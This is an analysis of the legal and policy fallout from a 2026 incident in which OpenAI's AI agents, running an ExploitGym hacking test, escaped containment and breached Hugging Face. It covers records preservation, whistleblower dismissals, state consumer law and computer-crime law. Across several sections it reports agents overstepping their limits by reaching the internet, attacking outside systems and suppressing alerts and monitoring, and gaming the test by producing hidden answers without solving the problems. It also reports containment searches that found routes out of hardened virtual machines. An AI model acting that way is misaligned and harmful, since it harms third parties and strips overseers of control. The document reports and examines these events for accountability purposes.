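Hugging Face's records provide an outside check on OpenAI's. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) breaks its count of about 17,600 actions down by day: 3,779 on 9 July, 1,135 on 10 July, 7,677 on 11 July, 3,892 on 12 July and 1,130 on 13 July. OpenAI's transcripts should account for most of these actions. If they covered nearly all the actions on 10 July but only half of those on 11 July, a reviewer would look for missing runs from 11 July. Extra actions in OpenAI's transcripts would be less suspicious, because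 Hugging Face's count is incomplete.

The two companies' published timelines already differ on one point. Hugging Face's reconstruction, which Schneier quoted, begins at 02:28 UTC on 9 July and relies on logs from an outside system that the agent had used. This was probably the application hosted on Modal, but OpenAI says code first ran successfully there at 08:30, six hours later. The earliest entries may be failed attempts, or they may come from a different system. A reviewer could find out which by comparing the original log entries. Agents had also controlled the Modal application, so its logs are independent of OpenAI but not of OpenAI's agents.

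### The New York Times order

OpenAI had already preserved far more records in the copyright case brought by the New York Times and other publishers. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to "preserve and segregate" all output logs that it would otherwise delete from then on. The order covered ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, which OpenAI normally removed within 30 days, and those that privacy laws might require it to erase. The publishers suspected that people who used ChatGPT to get around a newspaper's paywall would be especially likely to delete their chats.

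OpenAI objected that it had promised users it would delete their conversations, and that the order would keep the private conversations of a vast number of people who had nothing to do with the case. Wang excluded ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, but otherwise left the order in place. She also refused to let a user join the case to argue for privacy. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

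In October 2025 Wang approved a joint proposal from the two sides to end the preservation order, which freed OpenAI from keeping new logs after 26 September. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already saved and continue preserving logs from certain accounts that the publishers had flagged. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

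OpenAI's privacy objection would be much weaker for the breach records, because they come mainly from its own tests and OpenAI wrote that the breach did not affect its customers' data. OpenAI's staff, Hugging Face and the owners of the accounts that agents used have privacy interests, but restricting access to the records would protect those interests well enough.

OpenAI could ask Stein to overturn Wang's order, but if it thinks the attorneys general's letter goes too far, its practical option is to negotiate with them. It could model its proposal on the 2025 agreement, keeping everything it has already set aside but no longer saving logs from new, unrelated evaluations after a set date. OpenAI would struggle to argue that it is technically unable to separate and store the breach records, because it did the same with ChatGPT's deleted conversations for more than four months.

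## Protecting staff who report problems and stopping the tests

Besides asking OpenAI to keep its records, the attorneys general wanted it not to punish staff who reported problems and to stop one kind of hacking test. These demands were more intrusive than the request to keep records because they affected whom the company could dismiss and how it could study its own models.

### Which reports the law protects

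The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories demanded that no staff face adverse action for "protected whistleblowing activity" or for reporting "unlawful or harmful activities". They did not define "protected whistleblowing activity", which lawyers normally use to mean a report that a statute protects from retaliation. Whether a report qualifies depends on who makes it, who receives it and what it is about.

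Federal law protects private-sector employees who report wrongdoing only when their reports concern particular subjects, such as nuclear safety or financial fraud. So an OpenAI engineer who warns that a sandbox is not secure has little federal protection unless the warning also concerns a crime or a fraud on investors. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would protect employees who report serious AI dangers or violations of law.

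California's SB 53, a law on the developers of the most powerful AI models, goes further. It took effect in January 2026 and has its own whistleblower section. The table compares it with three other laws that OpenAI's staff might rely on.

| Law | Who can use it | Who must receive the report | What the report must be about |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 |
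| Labor Code section 1102.5 (California) | Any employee | A government agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to deal with the problem | A violation of any law or regulation |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act (federal) | Employees of publicly traded companies and their contractors | A federal agency, Congress or a superior | Fraud on shareholders and some other frauds |
| 18 U.S.C. 1513(e) (federal) | Anyone | A law enforcement officer | A possible federal crime |

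SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The July breach fell far short of that threshold, so an engineer who had predicted it exactly might have had no protection on this ground. The other ground is more useful because it would cover a warning that OpenAI was breaking its own safety framework, which SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow.

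Neither California law covers an employee who goes to a journalist or an outside research group, and SB 53 leaves out contractors. The attorneys general's demand is broader, because "harmful" activities include tests that are dangerous but legal, and it applies no matter who received the report. But nobody can sue OpenAI just for disobeying the letter, so its California staff would have to rely mainly on California's laws, which the fifteen attorneys general cannot enforce.

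Months before the breach, two employees told OpenAI's executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by House Democrats, who cited the New York Times. SB 53 would protect the two employees if they worked on safety risks and reasonably believed that OpenAI was violating its framework. If they simply thought the monitoring was poor, their protection under that law is doubtful, although the attorneys general's demand would probably cover them.

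### The October dismissals

About two months after the letter, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three members of its safety staff. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October. On 9 October OpenAI announced that it had "parted ways" with them for a "breach of trust", after an investigation found that they had violated policies on handling sensitive information. The company added that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, via ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

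Two of the three fired employees, Korbak and Balesni, had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the July breach. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. The third, Wang, was a program manager on the safety team. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or the breach (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

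Korbak gave a different account. He wrote that OpenAI told him in person, but not in writing, that it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR. He added that talking to METR was his job. Wang wrote that OpenAI said it fired her for accessing an executive's email. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term corporate interests. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that the three considered the stated reasons pretexts. OpenAI has repeatedly denied this.

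*OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a joint letter from Korbak, Wang and Balesni to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, answered the allegations they knew about. They denied leaking information to a news site about a model design that would be harder to monitor. They wrote that Korbak had tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still developing during the investigation, and that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang, they said, had received access to the executive's email for recruiting and had asked IT to remove it when she no longer needed it. They added that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

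Another possible reason emerged later in October. Constantin reported that OpenAI had checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research. METR lists Greenblatt as one of the three contributors to the outside investigation of the breach. The researchers say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. They presumably mean without permission, since METR's investigators were working with confidential transcripts.

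The disappearing messages also bear on the preservation demand, because messages between OpenAI's staff and an investigator about the breach would fall under category 4, which covers internal investigations and public statements. If the researchers were subject to a litigation hold and their chats dealt with the investigation, OpenAI had a legitimate reason to object to automatic deletion. It has not publicly given that reason, and if it was worried about losing evidence, it could have told the researchers to change the setting.

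#### Did OpenAI go against the letter?

Whether the dismissals went against the attorneys general's demand depends on OpenAI's reasons, which the public evidence does not settle. Korbak's case comes closest to a violation. OpenAI went against the demand if it punished him for telling METR about harmful activity, but the demand did not protect him if he broke a clear rule about material unrelated to harm. The reason Wang says she was given does not involve reporting harm by OpenAI, although she did report her own mistake.

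All three would find it harder to claim protection under the statutes. Reports to METR are not protected under either California law because METR is neither a government agency nor an employee's superior. Balesni's discussions with board members and senior executives fit the statutes better, but he would have to show that he had warned them of a catastrophic danger or a violation. The joint letter describes his work as negotiating commitments between companies.

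If any of the three did make a protected report, California law would require them to show only that the report contributed to the dismissal to prove retaliation. OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. For some protected reports, the law also presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days of the report, a period that would reach back to early July.

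OpenAI's file on its own investigation would be the best evidence. It should show when the investigation started, who requested it, which written rule each person broke and whether colleagues had done the same without losing their jobs. Category 11 of the preservation demand, which covers personnel, arguably applies to the file because two of the three had investigated the breach.

The dispute resembles an earlier one over OpenAI's 2024 dismissal of the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The official reason was that he had leaked information in a document he shared with outside researchers. By his account, the company told him that he was being fired rather than warned because of a memo he had written about security. The blog post *OpenAI 8 the right to warn* called this likely retaliation if his statements were true. In both cases the company's reason rested on a rule about confidential information,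 and outsiders could not check it.

None of the fifteen attorneys general appears to have commented publicly on the October dismissals, but twenty House Democrats did in a letter of 29 October led by Greg Casar. They called the three fired employees "apparent whistleblowers" and asked Altman to promise not to fire staff for sharing safety information. They also asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. They wanted answers by 13 November.

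### Alabama's request for names

Alabama's subpoena, issued on 20 August, complicated the letter's demand that OpenAI protect whistleblowers. In request 8, the state asked OpenAI to identify everyone who had ever raised a safety concern about any test of its models. The Next Web argued that the request and the protection work together.

A list of the staff who reported problems would let Alabama's investigators approach witnesses without relying on OpenAI to choose them. Investigators could also check later whether anyone on the list had lost their job, and OpenAI would know that they could. If the list included dates, it would also show what warnings the company had received before July.

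But OpenAI would have to compile the list first, which would give its managers and lawyers a single document naming everyone who had complained, including people who had raised concerns only within their own team. SB 53 requires large developers to let safety staff report problems anonymously, and a company searching for names could be tempted to work out who those people were. Anonymity matters to AI researchers. When current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in 2024 asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who disclose risks publicly after other routes fail, about half of them signed anonymously, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

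OpenAI's answer was due on 14 September, about two weeks before the news of the dismissals. No public evidence connects the answer to the dismissals. Still, an investigator looking into the dismissals should ask whether OpenAI had drawn up a list by then, who had seen it and whether the three people dismissed were on it.

Alabama could get most of what it needs with less risk to staff. Outside lawyers could prepare the list and keep it from managers, identifying each person by a code number and leaving anonymous reports anonymous. The state would receive the text and date of each concern and OpenAI's response, which would be enough to show that the company had been warned. It could then ask for the names of the people it wanted to interview, after the lawyers had told them of the request and offered them independent advice.

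### The argument over the tests

The attorneys general asked OpenAI to stop only those internal evaluations that prompt its models "to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". That clearly includes ExploitGym, but probably not a test that asks a model to find a flaw and explain how to repair it, because the model never has to attack anything.

The main argument for stopping the tests is that they endanger people who never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face and its customers gained nothing from OpenAI's test and had to deal with the consequences. The other argument is that nobody had shown the tests could be contained. When OpenAI resumed testing after its repairs in early July, agents were back on the internet within about a day.

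Later disclosures strengthened both arguments. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The count is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI considers a loss of control, and some cases may have harmed nobody. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's agents attacked or gained unauthorised access to other targets, including foreign government databases of health information. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

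OpenAI defends testing with its filters off by arguing that it cannot design safeguards for abilities it has not measured. It also expects other developers' models, including open-source ones, to reach similar abilities soon. If so, stopping the tests at one company would leave defenders knowing less about attacks that would come anyway.

ExploitGym's early results show how quickly those abilities change. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and three other institutions built the test and published it in May 2026. GPT-5.4 solved 54 of its 898 problems, GPT-5.5 solved 120, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 157, according to figures quoted by Willison (2026) in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*. A company that skipped the test for one version could have badly underestimated the next. California's SB 53 requires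 large developers to explain how they assess whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, including through cyberattacks, but it does not prescribe any particular test.

This is a good argument for measuring hacking ability, but a poor defence of how OpenAI did it in July. Agents could produce the correct hidden text without solving the problems, so the scores would have been unreliable even if no agent had reached the internet. OpenAI could also have measured the agents' ability with its monitors on.

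Some evidence suggests that safer tests are possible. After the breach, OpenAI measured how often a model tries to compromise the surrounding systems during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software. If the model scores about as well with that setup, OpenAI could keep most of the tests' benefit at much lower risk. If the setup lowers the scores, the company would still need to run some tests without it, under much stronger isolation.

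### What OpenAI had already stopped

OpenAI says it disabled ExploitGym on 20 July, two weeks before the attorneys general wrote. OpenAI's August technical report and summary describe the steps it took, and a post from October adds to them.

| Date | What OpenAI stopped or restarted |
|---|---|
| 19 July | Began stopping the ExploitGym runs in progress |
| 20 July | Blocked ExploitGym from running at all and removed it from its index of evaluations |
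| By 23 July | Shut down all work involving the unreleased model's family, apart from one version it found later. ExploitGym stayed disabled, and lower-risk hacking tests did not get automatic permission to restart |
| 25 July | Stopped all training and use of the unreleased model and models derived from it |
| 26 August | Reported that some research was slowly resuming, while its largest planned training run remained on hold |
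| 23 October | Described stronger containment and the resumption of training for its most advanced models |

OpenAI had therefore already stopped the best-known test that the attorneys general objected to. But they had asked it to stop every test of that kind, and the published accounts do not list the other tests. OpenAI's wording suggests that it intended to approve some lower-risk tests case by case.

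In August OpenAI set conditions for restarting work. It would review each project separately and restrict its environment and network access. Any training or evaluation that gave tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol would need a monitor reading the model's reasoning. For the most serious alerts, staff would have to pause the activity unless they confirmed within 30 minutes that the alert was false. OpenAI also promised clearer rules about who could stop a run and who could approve its restart. These would address the mistake of 27 June, when on-call staff let a test continue.

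In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and evaluation. The company had used its strongest models to look for ways out of them, and they found escapes from hardened virtual machines and new routes to the internet. Finding such weaknesses in a deliberate search is better than finding them during an ordinary test, but the weaknesses also show how hard containment is. The letter's wording might cover this search, since OpenAI was prompting its models to attack complex defences. Stopping every test that the letter literally covers could therefore prevent the company from producing the proof of safety that the attorneys general wanted.

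OpenAI does not appear to have announced that ExploitGym has resumed. The House Democrats wrote on 29 October that the company had paused training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, and asked it to continue the pause until independent oversight was in place. They may have meant different models from the ones OpenAI was starting to train again. Nothing public shows that OpenAI asked the fifteen attorneys general to approve its conditions before restarting any work.

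### What it would take to force a halt

The attorneys general used the legal phrase "cease and desist", but they would need an injunction from a judge to force OpenAI to stop a test. They wrote that the tests should stop until OpenAI showed it could run them responsibly. That puts the burden of proof on the company, although in court it would start with the states.

To get a temporary injunction from a federal court, the states would have to show that they were likely to win the case, that they were likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardships favoured them, and that an injunction was in the public interest. The Supreme Court set out this test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups wanted the US Navy to limit sonar training off California because it could injure whales. The Court lifted the limits that the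 Navy had challenged. It held that a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough and that the Navy's need for realistic training outweighed the groups' interests.

OpenAI could make an argument like the Navy's about realistic testing, but it would be weaker, because judges defer to the military on national defence and would not owe that deference to a private company. The states could also point to an actual break-in, while the Navy argued that 40 years of training had produced no documented injuries to marine mammals in the area.

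State courts apply their own tests, some of which are easier for a government to meet. Under the Supreme Court of California's decision in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), if a law specifically allows an injunction and the government shows that it will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut this by showing that it would suffer grave or irreparable harm.

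The choice of legal claim also affects whether a court could stop the tests, because an injunction has to address the violation. The attorneys general mentioned consumer-protection law in their letter. If they proved that OpenAI had misled customers about its safety, the natural remedy would be an order to stop misleading them. OpenAI might be able to comply by describing its tests honestly while continuing to run them.

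To stop the tests directly, a state would need a legal claim that the testing is unlawful. California, which did not sign the letter, is trying this approach. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco, alleging among other things that the company's practices are a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the public's rights. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change those practices and give up any profits from them. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

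The same claim would be harder to bring in some of the fifteen states. In 2021 the Supreme Court of Oklahoma threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids, refusing to extend public nuisance law to the making, marketing and selling of a legal product. Oklahoma's attorney general could argue that OpenAI's tests are an activity, not a product, but would still have to show a threat to the public in Oklahoma.

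Disabling ExploitGym also helps OpenAI. An injunction is meant to prevent future harm, so a state has to show a real danger that the conduct will happen again. The Supreme Court explained in *United States v. W. T. Grant Co.* (1953) that a company cannot defeat a case just by stopping when it gets caught. Judges may still take the change into account. OpenAI's plans to restart some of its research would help the states, as would evidence that it had resumed similar tests under another name.

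A judge would also need more precise wording than the attorneys general used. Federal injunctions must describe in reasonable detail what they forbid, and "complex attack paths" is too vague for engineers to know which tests are covered. An order could set conditions for any test in which a model tries to break into a computer system: no route to the internet, a working monitor, a person on duty with authority to stop the run, and an outside check of the sandbox beforehand. OpenAI would struggle to call the first three unworkable, since it adopted much the same measures after the breach.

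## Whether state consumer law reaches the breach

A state would have to show that OpenAI had broken a law before a court could penalise the company or order it to change its conduct. The Iowa Attorney General and the other signatories raised consumer-protection and data-privacy law in their letter, but they did not name a statute or describe a violation.

The attorneys general could have had four claims in mind: that OpenAI deceived consumers, treated them unfairly, failed to meet a duty regarding personal data, or committed a computer crime. On the public evidence, deception is the most promising claim for a state and computer crime is the least promising, but none is strong yet.

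### What the Alabama and Iowa statutes prohibit

Alabama is investigating OpenAI under its Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Code of Alabama's *Section 8-19-5* (2022) lists 27 acts that are illegal "in the conduct of any trade or commerce". Many are specific, such as winding back a car's odometer or running a pyramid scheme. Three could plausibly apply to OpenAI: claiming that goods or services have qualities they lack, claiming that they meet a standard they do not, and "any other unconscionable, false, misleading, or deceptive act or practice". The list contains no general ban on unfair practices.

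The definitions favour the state. The Code of Alabama's *Section 8-19-3* (2023) defines trade or commerce to include advertising and selling services, as well as "any trade or commerce affecting the people of this state". A company acts knowingly if it was aware of something or if a reasonable person in its position would have been. The alerts that OpenAI's staff misjudged before the breach could therefore count against the company.

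Iowa's law, in the 2021 text of the Iowa Legislature's *Consumer frauds*, prohibits more conduct but requires a closer link to a sale.

| | Alabama | Iowa |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | False claims about quality or characteristics, and any other misleading act | Anything that tends to mislead a substantial number of consumers about a material fact |
| Unfairness | No general ban, but "unconscionable" acts are illegal | Substantial, unavoidable injury to consumers that the benefits do not outweigh |
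| Link to business | Trade or commerce, including any that affects Alabamians | The sale, lease or advertisement of goods or services |
| Maximum penalty | $2,000 per knowing violation | $40,000 per violation |
| Penalty for breaking an injunction | $25,000 per violation | $5,000 for each day of intentional violation |

These penalties are small for a company of OpenAI's size. If a court treated each of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's count as a separate violation of Alabama's law, the maximum penalty would be about $35 million. No court is likely to count that way, because the law penalises trade practices, not the steps of a hack. In Iowa, repeating the same conduct to more people does not by itself create more violations, so three misleading statements might cost OpenAI $120,000.

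An injunction would be a greater threat. *Section 8-19-8* of the Code of Alabama (2023) lets the attorney general seek one against a company that is only "about to" break the law. A court can also ban a company from doing business in the state for continuous and wilful violations. The attorney general must normally give the company a chance to settle before suing, but can skip this step after deciding that the company means to continue the illegal practice.

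*Section 8-19-11* of the Code of Alabama (2023) also excuses a company from penalties if it proves it had reasonable procedures for complying with the act. For a deception claim, these might include a legal review of public statements. The drafts the attorneys general asked OpenAI to keep could therefore help the company as well as the states.

### Deception

*Section 8-19-6* of the Code of Alabama (2021) requires the state's courts to give "great weight" to federal authorities' interpretations of the Federal Trade Commission Act. Since 1983, the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, has treated a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choices.

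The Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue* notes that American agencies have taken action against companies for allegedly misrepresenting their cybersecurity before a breach. To make a similar claim against OpenAI, a state would look for a promise about its security, such as an assurance that it isolated and monitored its hacking tests. The attorneys general did not quote one from before the breach, which is the biggest gap in the claim. Most of the relevant statements they could find today came afterwards.

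| Date | What OpenAI told the public | What is now known | Weakness as a deception claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 July | Its own security team had discovered the activity | The team needed Hugging Face's information to connect that activity with the breach | The statement is true in a narrow sense |
| 28 July | No model planned for upcoming release was involved in exploiting Hugging Face | A model related to Astra had attacked OpenAI's own systems | The statement is accurate but incomplete |
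| 26 August | It had run tests like ExploitGym "in a secure environment" | Agents had reached the internet in May and taken over a connected service in June | OpenAI disclosed both failures in the same report |
| 26 August | The breach had no impact on its customers' data | Nothing public contradicts this | There is no known falsehood |

The heading in OpenAI's technical report that claims a secure environment is the hardest statement to reconcile with the facts, but anyone who read on would have learned how the environment failed. The July statements are more useful to a state because OpenAI gave the public no fuller account for about a month. One of them also concerns upcoming models, and a customer deciding whether to keep paying for ChatGPT might have wanted to know that a model related to the next one had attacked its developer's systems. A state would have to argue that OpenAI misled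 people with a half-truth.

No customer is publicly known to have relied on any of these statements. Iowa may not need such a customer, because its law applies "whether or not a person has in fact been misled, deceived, or damaged". The attorney general generally does not have to prove reliance, damages or intent to deceive to obtain an injunction or repayment. The Supreme Court of Iowa quoted that rule in *State ex rel. Attorney Gen. of Iowa v. Autor*.

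The rule has an exception for concealment. If Iowa accused OpenAI of hiding the May and June incidents from its customers, the state would have to prove that the company intended people to rely on its silence. It would also have to prove the other points that the rule normally exempts it from proving.

Alabama's consumer law allows a private lawsuit only if a violation caused monetary damage, usually to a consumer (Ala. Code § 8-19-10). The sections on the attorney general's injunctions and penalties do not require such damage, but the state would still have to show that a reasonable consumer could have been misled about something important.

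Investigators looking for an earlier promise could start with OpenAI's published safety framework, then check its sales material and contracts with business customers. The Next Web reported that OpenAI rewrote the framework after the breach, so investigators would need the version in force in July. The deception claim would be much stronger if OpenAI had promised to monitor all its hacking tests and internal messages showed that staff knew it was not doing so.

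OpenAI should also be careful about what it advertises now. In Iowa, a company that advertises how well a product performs must be able to show that it had a reasonable basis when it made the claim. If OpenAI promoted Codex, its coding product, by citing its finding that the product's usual instructions and software sharply reduce attacks on surrounding systems, Iowa could ask for the evidence. OpenAI has called the experiments behind that finding preliminary.

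### Unfairness

An unfairness claim fits the breach itself better than a deception claim, because a state would not need to show that OpenAI made a false statement. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) similarly said it was investigating whether OpenAI's "inability or unwillingness to ensure the safety of its products" violated consumer law. But Alabama's list of illegal practices doesn't include unsafe conduct as such. The state could argue that the testing was "unconscionable", and that federal law, to which Alabama courts give great weight, also bans unfair practices. OpenAI could reply that Alabama's legislature chose not to include the word "unfair".

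Iowa bans unfair practices, but the state would have to prove an injury to consumers. Its definition covers only a practice that "causes" substantial injury, while the federal test also covers one that is "likely to cause" it. In Iowa, it would therefore not be enough to show that the agents could have done far more damage with the access they had.

OpenAI's customers are unlikely to have suffered that injury, because OpenAI says the breach did not affect their data. Hugging Face's users are more likely to have suffered it. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents found 14 users' login credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the message board. Agents also downloaded a 16 MB private archive belonging to CyberGym, encrypted it and uploaded it in five parts to a public dataset. One agent read ten protected rows of a dataset used to evaluate models. The private material that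 agents are known to have reached is mostly test data belonging to AI researchers.

Those researchers may not count as consumers. Alabama limits the term to people who buy something for personal, family or household use. Iowa's consumer fraud law defines the word only for free offers, which leaves more room to argue that the researchers qualify. A court would still have to find the injury substantial, and no Hugging Face user is publicly known to have lost money.

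The Federal Trade Commission had much more evidence in *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide Corp.* (2015), in which a federal appeals court let it pursue a hotel group for unfairly lax security. The agency alleged that hackers had stolen payment card information from more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraud losses. Wyndham's customers had also given the company their data, whereas Hugging Face's users had no relationship with OpenAI that was relevant to the breach.

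The other parts of Iowa's definition are easier to meet. Users whose private files were on Hugging Face's servers could not have avoided the intrusion, although OpenAI could blame people who had left their login details publicly visible. OpenAI would also argue that testing benefits consumers by showing what safeguards its models need. The state could answer that a court should weigh only the benefit of testing without adequate isolation and monitoring, which is much smaller than that of testing in general.

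### Data privacy

Alabama's data-breach law requires companies to notify residents when somebody steals certain sensitive information about them and the theft is reasonably likely to cause substantial harm. Such information includes a person's name together with a Social Security number, bank details or medical history. The law's enforcement section, reproduced by Casemine, allows penalties of up to $500,000 per breach under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act if a company wilfully or recklessly fails to notify. A company can also owe up to $5,000 for each day of delay.

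The duty to notify people about data taken from Hugging Face would most naturally fall on the company, which held the data and knows who its users are. In July it was still assessing whether the breach had affected partners or customers, The Record reported. Hugging Face probably had nobody in Alabama to notify under this law unless the few customer records and datasets the agent read contained sensitive information about the state's residents.

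OpenAI's position is less clear because its agents took the data and stored some of it on OpenAI's systems. The law firm Foley Hoag wrote in *When AI Becomes The Hacker* (2026) that it "is not yet clear" whether a company must give notice when its AI causes a breach at another company. A state could argue that OpenAI acquired the information when its agents downloaded it. OpenAI could answer that notification laws are for companies that lose data, and that it did not know whom to contact. The argument matters only if the stolen files contained the kind of personal information the law covers.

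Several of the fifteen states, including Texas, Iowa and Utah, also have general privacy laws. The laws mainly regulate companies that decide why and how to use personal data and require them to protect it. OpenAI could argue that it never decided to collect anything from Hugging Face. A state would have a better case if OpenAI had kept personal data after discovering it and then used it or failed to secure it. According to The Next Web, Alabama's subpoena relied only on section 8-19-9, which gives the attorney general subpoena power under the consumer act, and did not cite a privacy or data-breach law.

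### Computer crime

The federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. The agents broke into Hugging Face's computers, but no one at OpenAI is known to have wanted them to. The lawyers Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) note in *AI Gone Rogue* that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes an intrusion.

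They suggest that a prosecutor could use the act's recklessness provision, arguing that OpenAI recklessly ignored a known risk by giving highly capable models a hacking task with safeguards off and a route to the internet. The damage would be easier to prove because recklessness is enough for that element, but the main obstacle would remain, since the defendant must still have accessed the computer intentionally.

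Schneier asked how the breach differed from the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student, Robert Morris, released in 1988. The worm spread much faster than Morris expected and disabled computers at universities and military sites. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991 even though he had not intended the damage. But Morris wrote the program to enter other people's computers, while OpenAI built a test that it meant to keep inside its own. A commenter on Schneier's blog saw the same difference and thought OpenAI's conduct looked more like recklessness.

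Cohen and colleagues also cite *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), where a court let a lawsuit proceed over a remote software update that allegedly damaged a car's system. Porsche had likewise meant to send the update to its customers' cars. Disputes over AI agents may yield a closer precedent, but the first major ruling did not provide one. On 5 August an appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed in its claim that Perplexity's agents had violated the act by accessing customer accounts. The Independent Tribune points out that those agents were working for human users.

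A prosecutor's best hope would be evidence that someone at OpenAI knew agents were entering outsiders' systems and let them continue. Deliberately avoiding the truth can also count as knowledge in criminal law. Staff saw an agent gain unauthorised internet access in late May, but that does not by itself show they knew it would break into another company.

The forum post *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* proposes changing the law to treat an AI's actions as those of the company that deployed it. Where the law requires intent, the question would be whether the AI had it. OpenAI would then be treated as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself. California has taken a smaller step with Assembly Bill 316, which stops defendants in civil cases from escaping liability by blaming the AI's autonomy. Neither the proposal nor the California law supplies the human intent that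 the federal act now requires.

Federal prosecutors would decide whether to bring charges. President Trump ordered them in June to prioritise cases against people who use AI to break into computers, but the order did not change what they have to prove. Victims can also sue under the act, though Hugging Face's chief executive has said he has no plans to. Foley Hoag thinks ordinary negligence may fit the facts better, since a plaintiff would not have to prove that OpenAI intended the breach. Such a claim would normally belong to Hugging Face or another victim, not to a state enforcing consumer law.

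### OpenAI's likely objections

OpenAI could object that an internal test is not trade or commerce. The model that did most of the hacking was unreleased and never for sale, and the law firm Lowenstein Sandler observed that none of the recent incidents at AI developers appeared to have happened in ordinary commercial use.

A state could reply that choosing safeguards through such tests is part of preparing products for sale, and that GPT-5.6 Sol was a commercial product. OpenAI's public account of the breach may also have had commercial value. An article in Lawfare argued that the apology "doubles as an advertisement" for how capable the company's models are, and noted that OpenAI had added Hugging Face to its programme for trusted users. This reply supports a deception claim better than an unfairness claim, because a public statement can promote a product even if the test it describes was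 private. In Iowa, the state would still have to link the statement to a sale or advertisement.

No victim is known in any of the fifteen states, but that is less of a problem for an investigation than for a lawsuit. Alabama can investigate to find out whether there was a victim. It asked OpenAI for documents showing harm to "any person", though The Next Web noted that none of its 16 requests mentions Alabama's consumers. The state could base a deception claim on the risk that its residents would be misled, but an unfairness claim in Iowa would eventually require proof of an injury.

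The breach also took place on computers that had no obvious connection with most of the states. A state could answer that OpenAI sells ChatGPT to its residents. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Montana Eighth Judicial District Court* (2021), the US Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit in Montana over a car that Ford had originally sold elsewhere. The crash had happened in Montana, and Ford sold and serviced the same model there. The Court required the lawsuit to relate to the company's business in the state. A claim that OpenAI misled ChatGPT customers in Alabama would probably meet that test, but a claim about a break-in at Hugging Face would have a much weaker connection to OpenAI's business there.

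### The federal effort to override state AI laws

Even a good claim under state law could fail if Congress preempted, or overrode, that law. A bipartisan House proposal in June 2026 would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. Later that month, the White House and Congress were discussing limits on some state AI laws in exchange for support for child-safety legislation, but they had no agreement or bill text, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

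Congress had not passed an override by early December. Lori Trahan, a Democrat who had worked on the June proposal, was by then promoting a revised bill called the FRONTIER Act. The newsletter Transformer reported that neither her bill nor the two other main proposals for regulating the most advanced AI would override stronger state laws.

The Trump administration has also tried to restrict state AI laws without waiting for Congress. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, has opposed each attempt since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase a state's AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and a federal agency can override state law only with authority from Congress.

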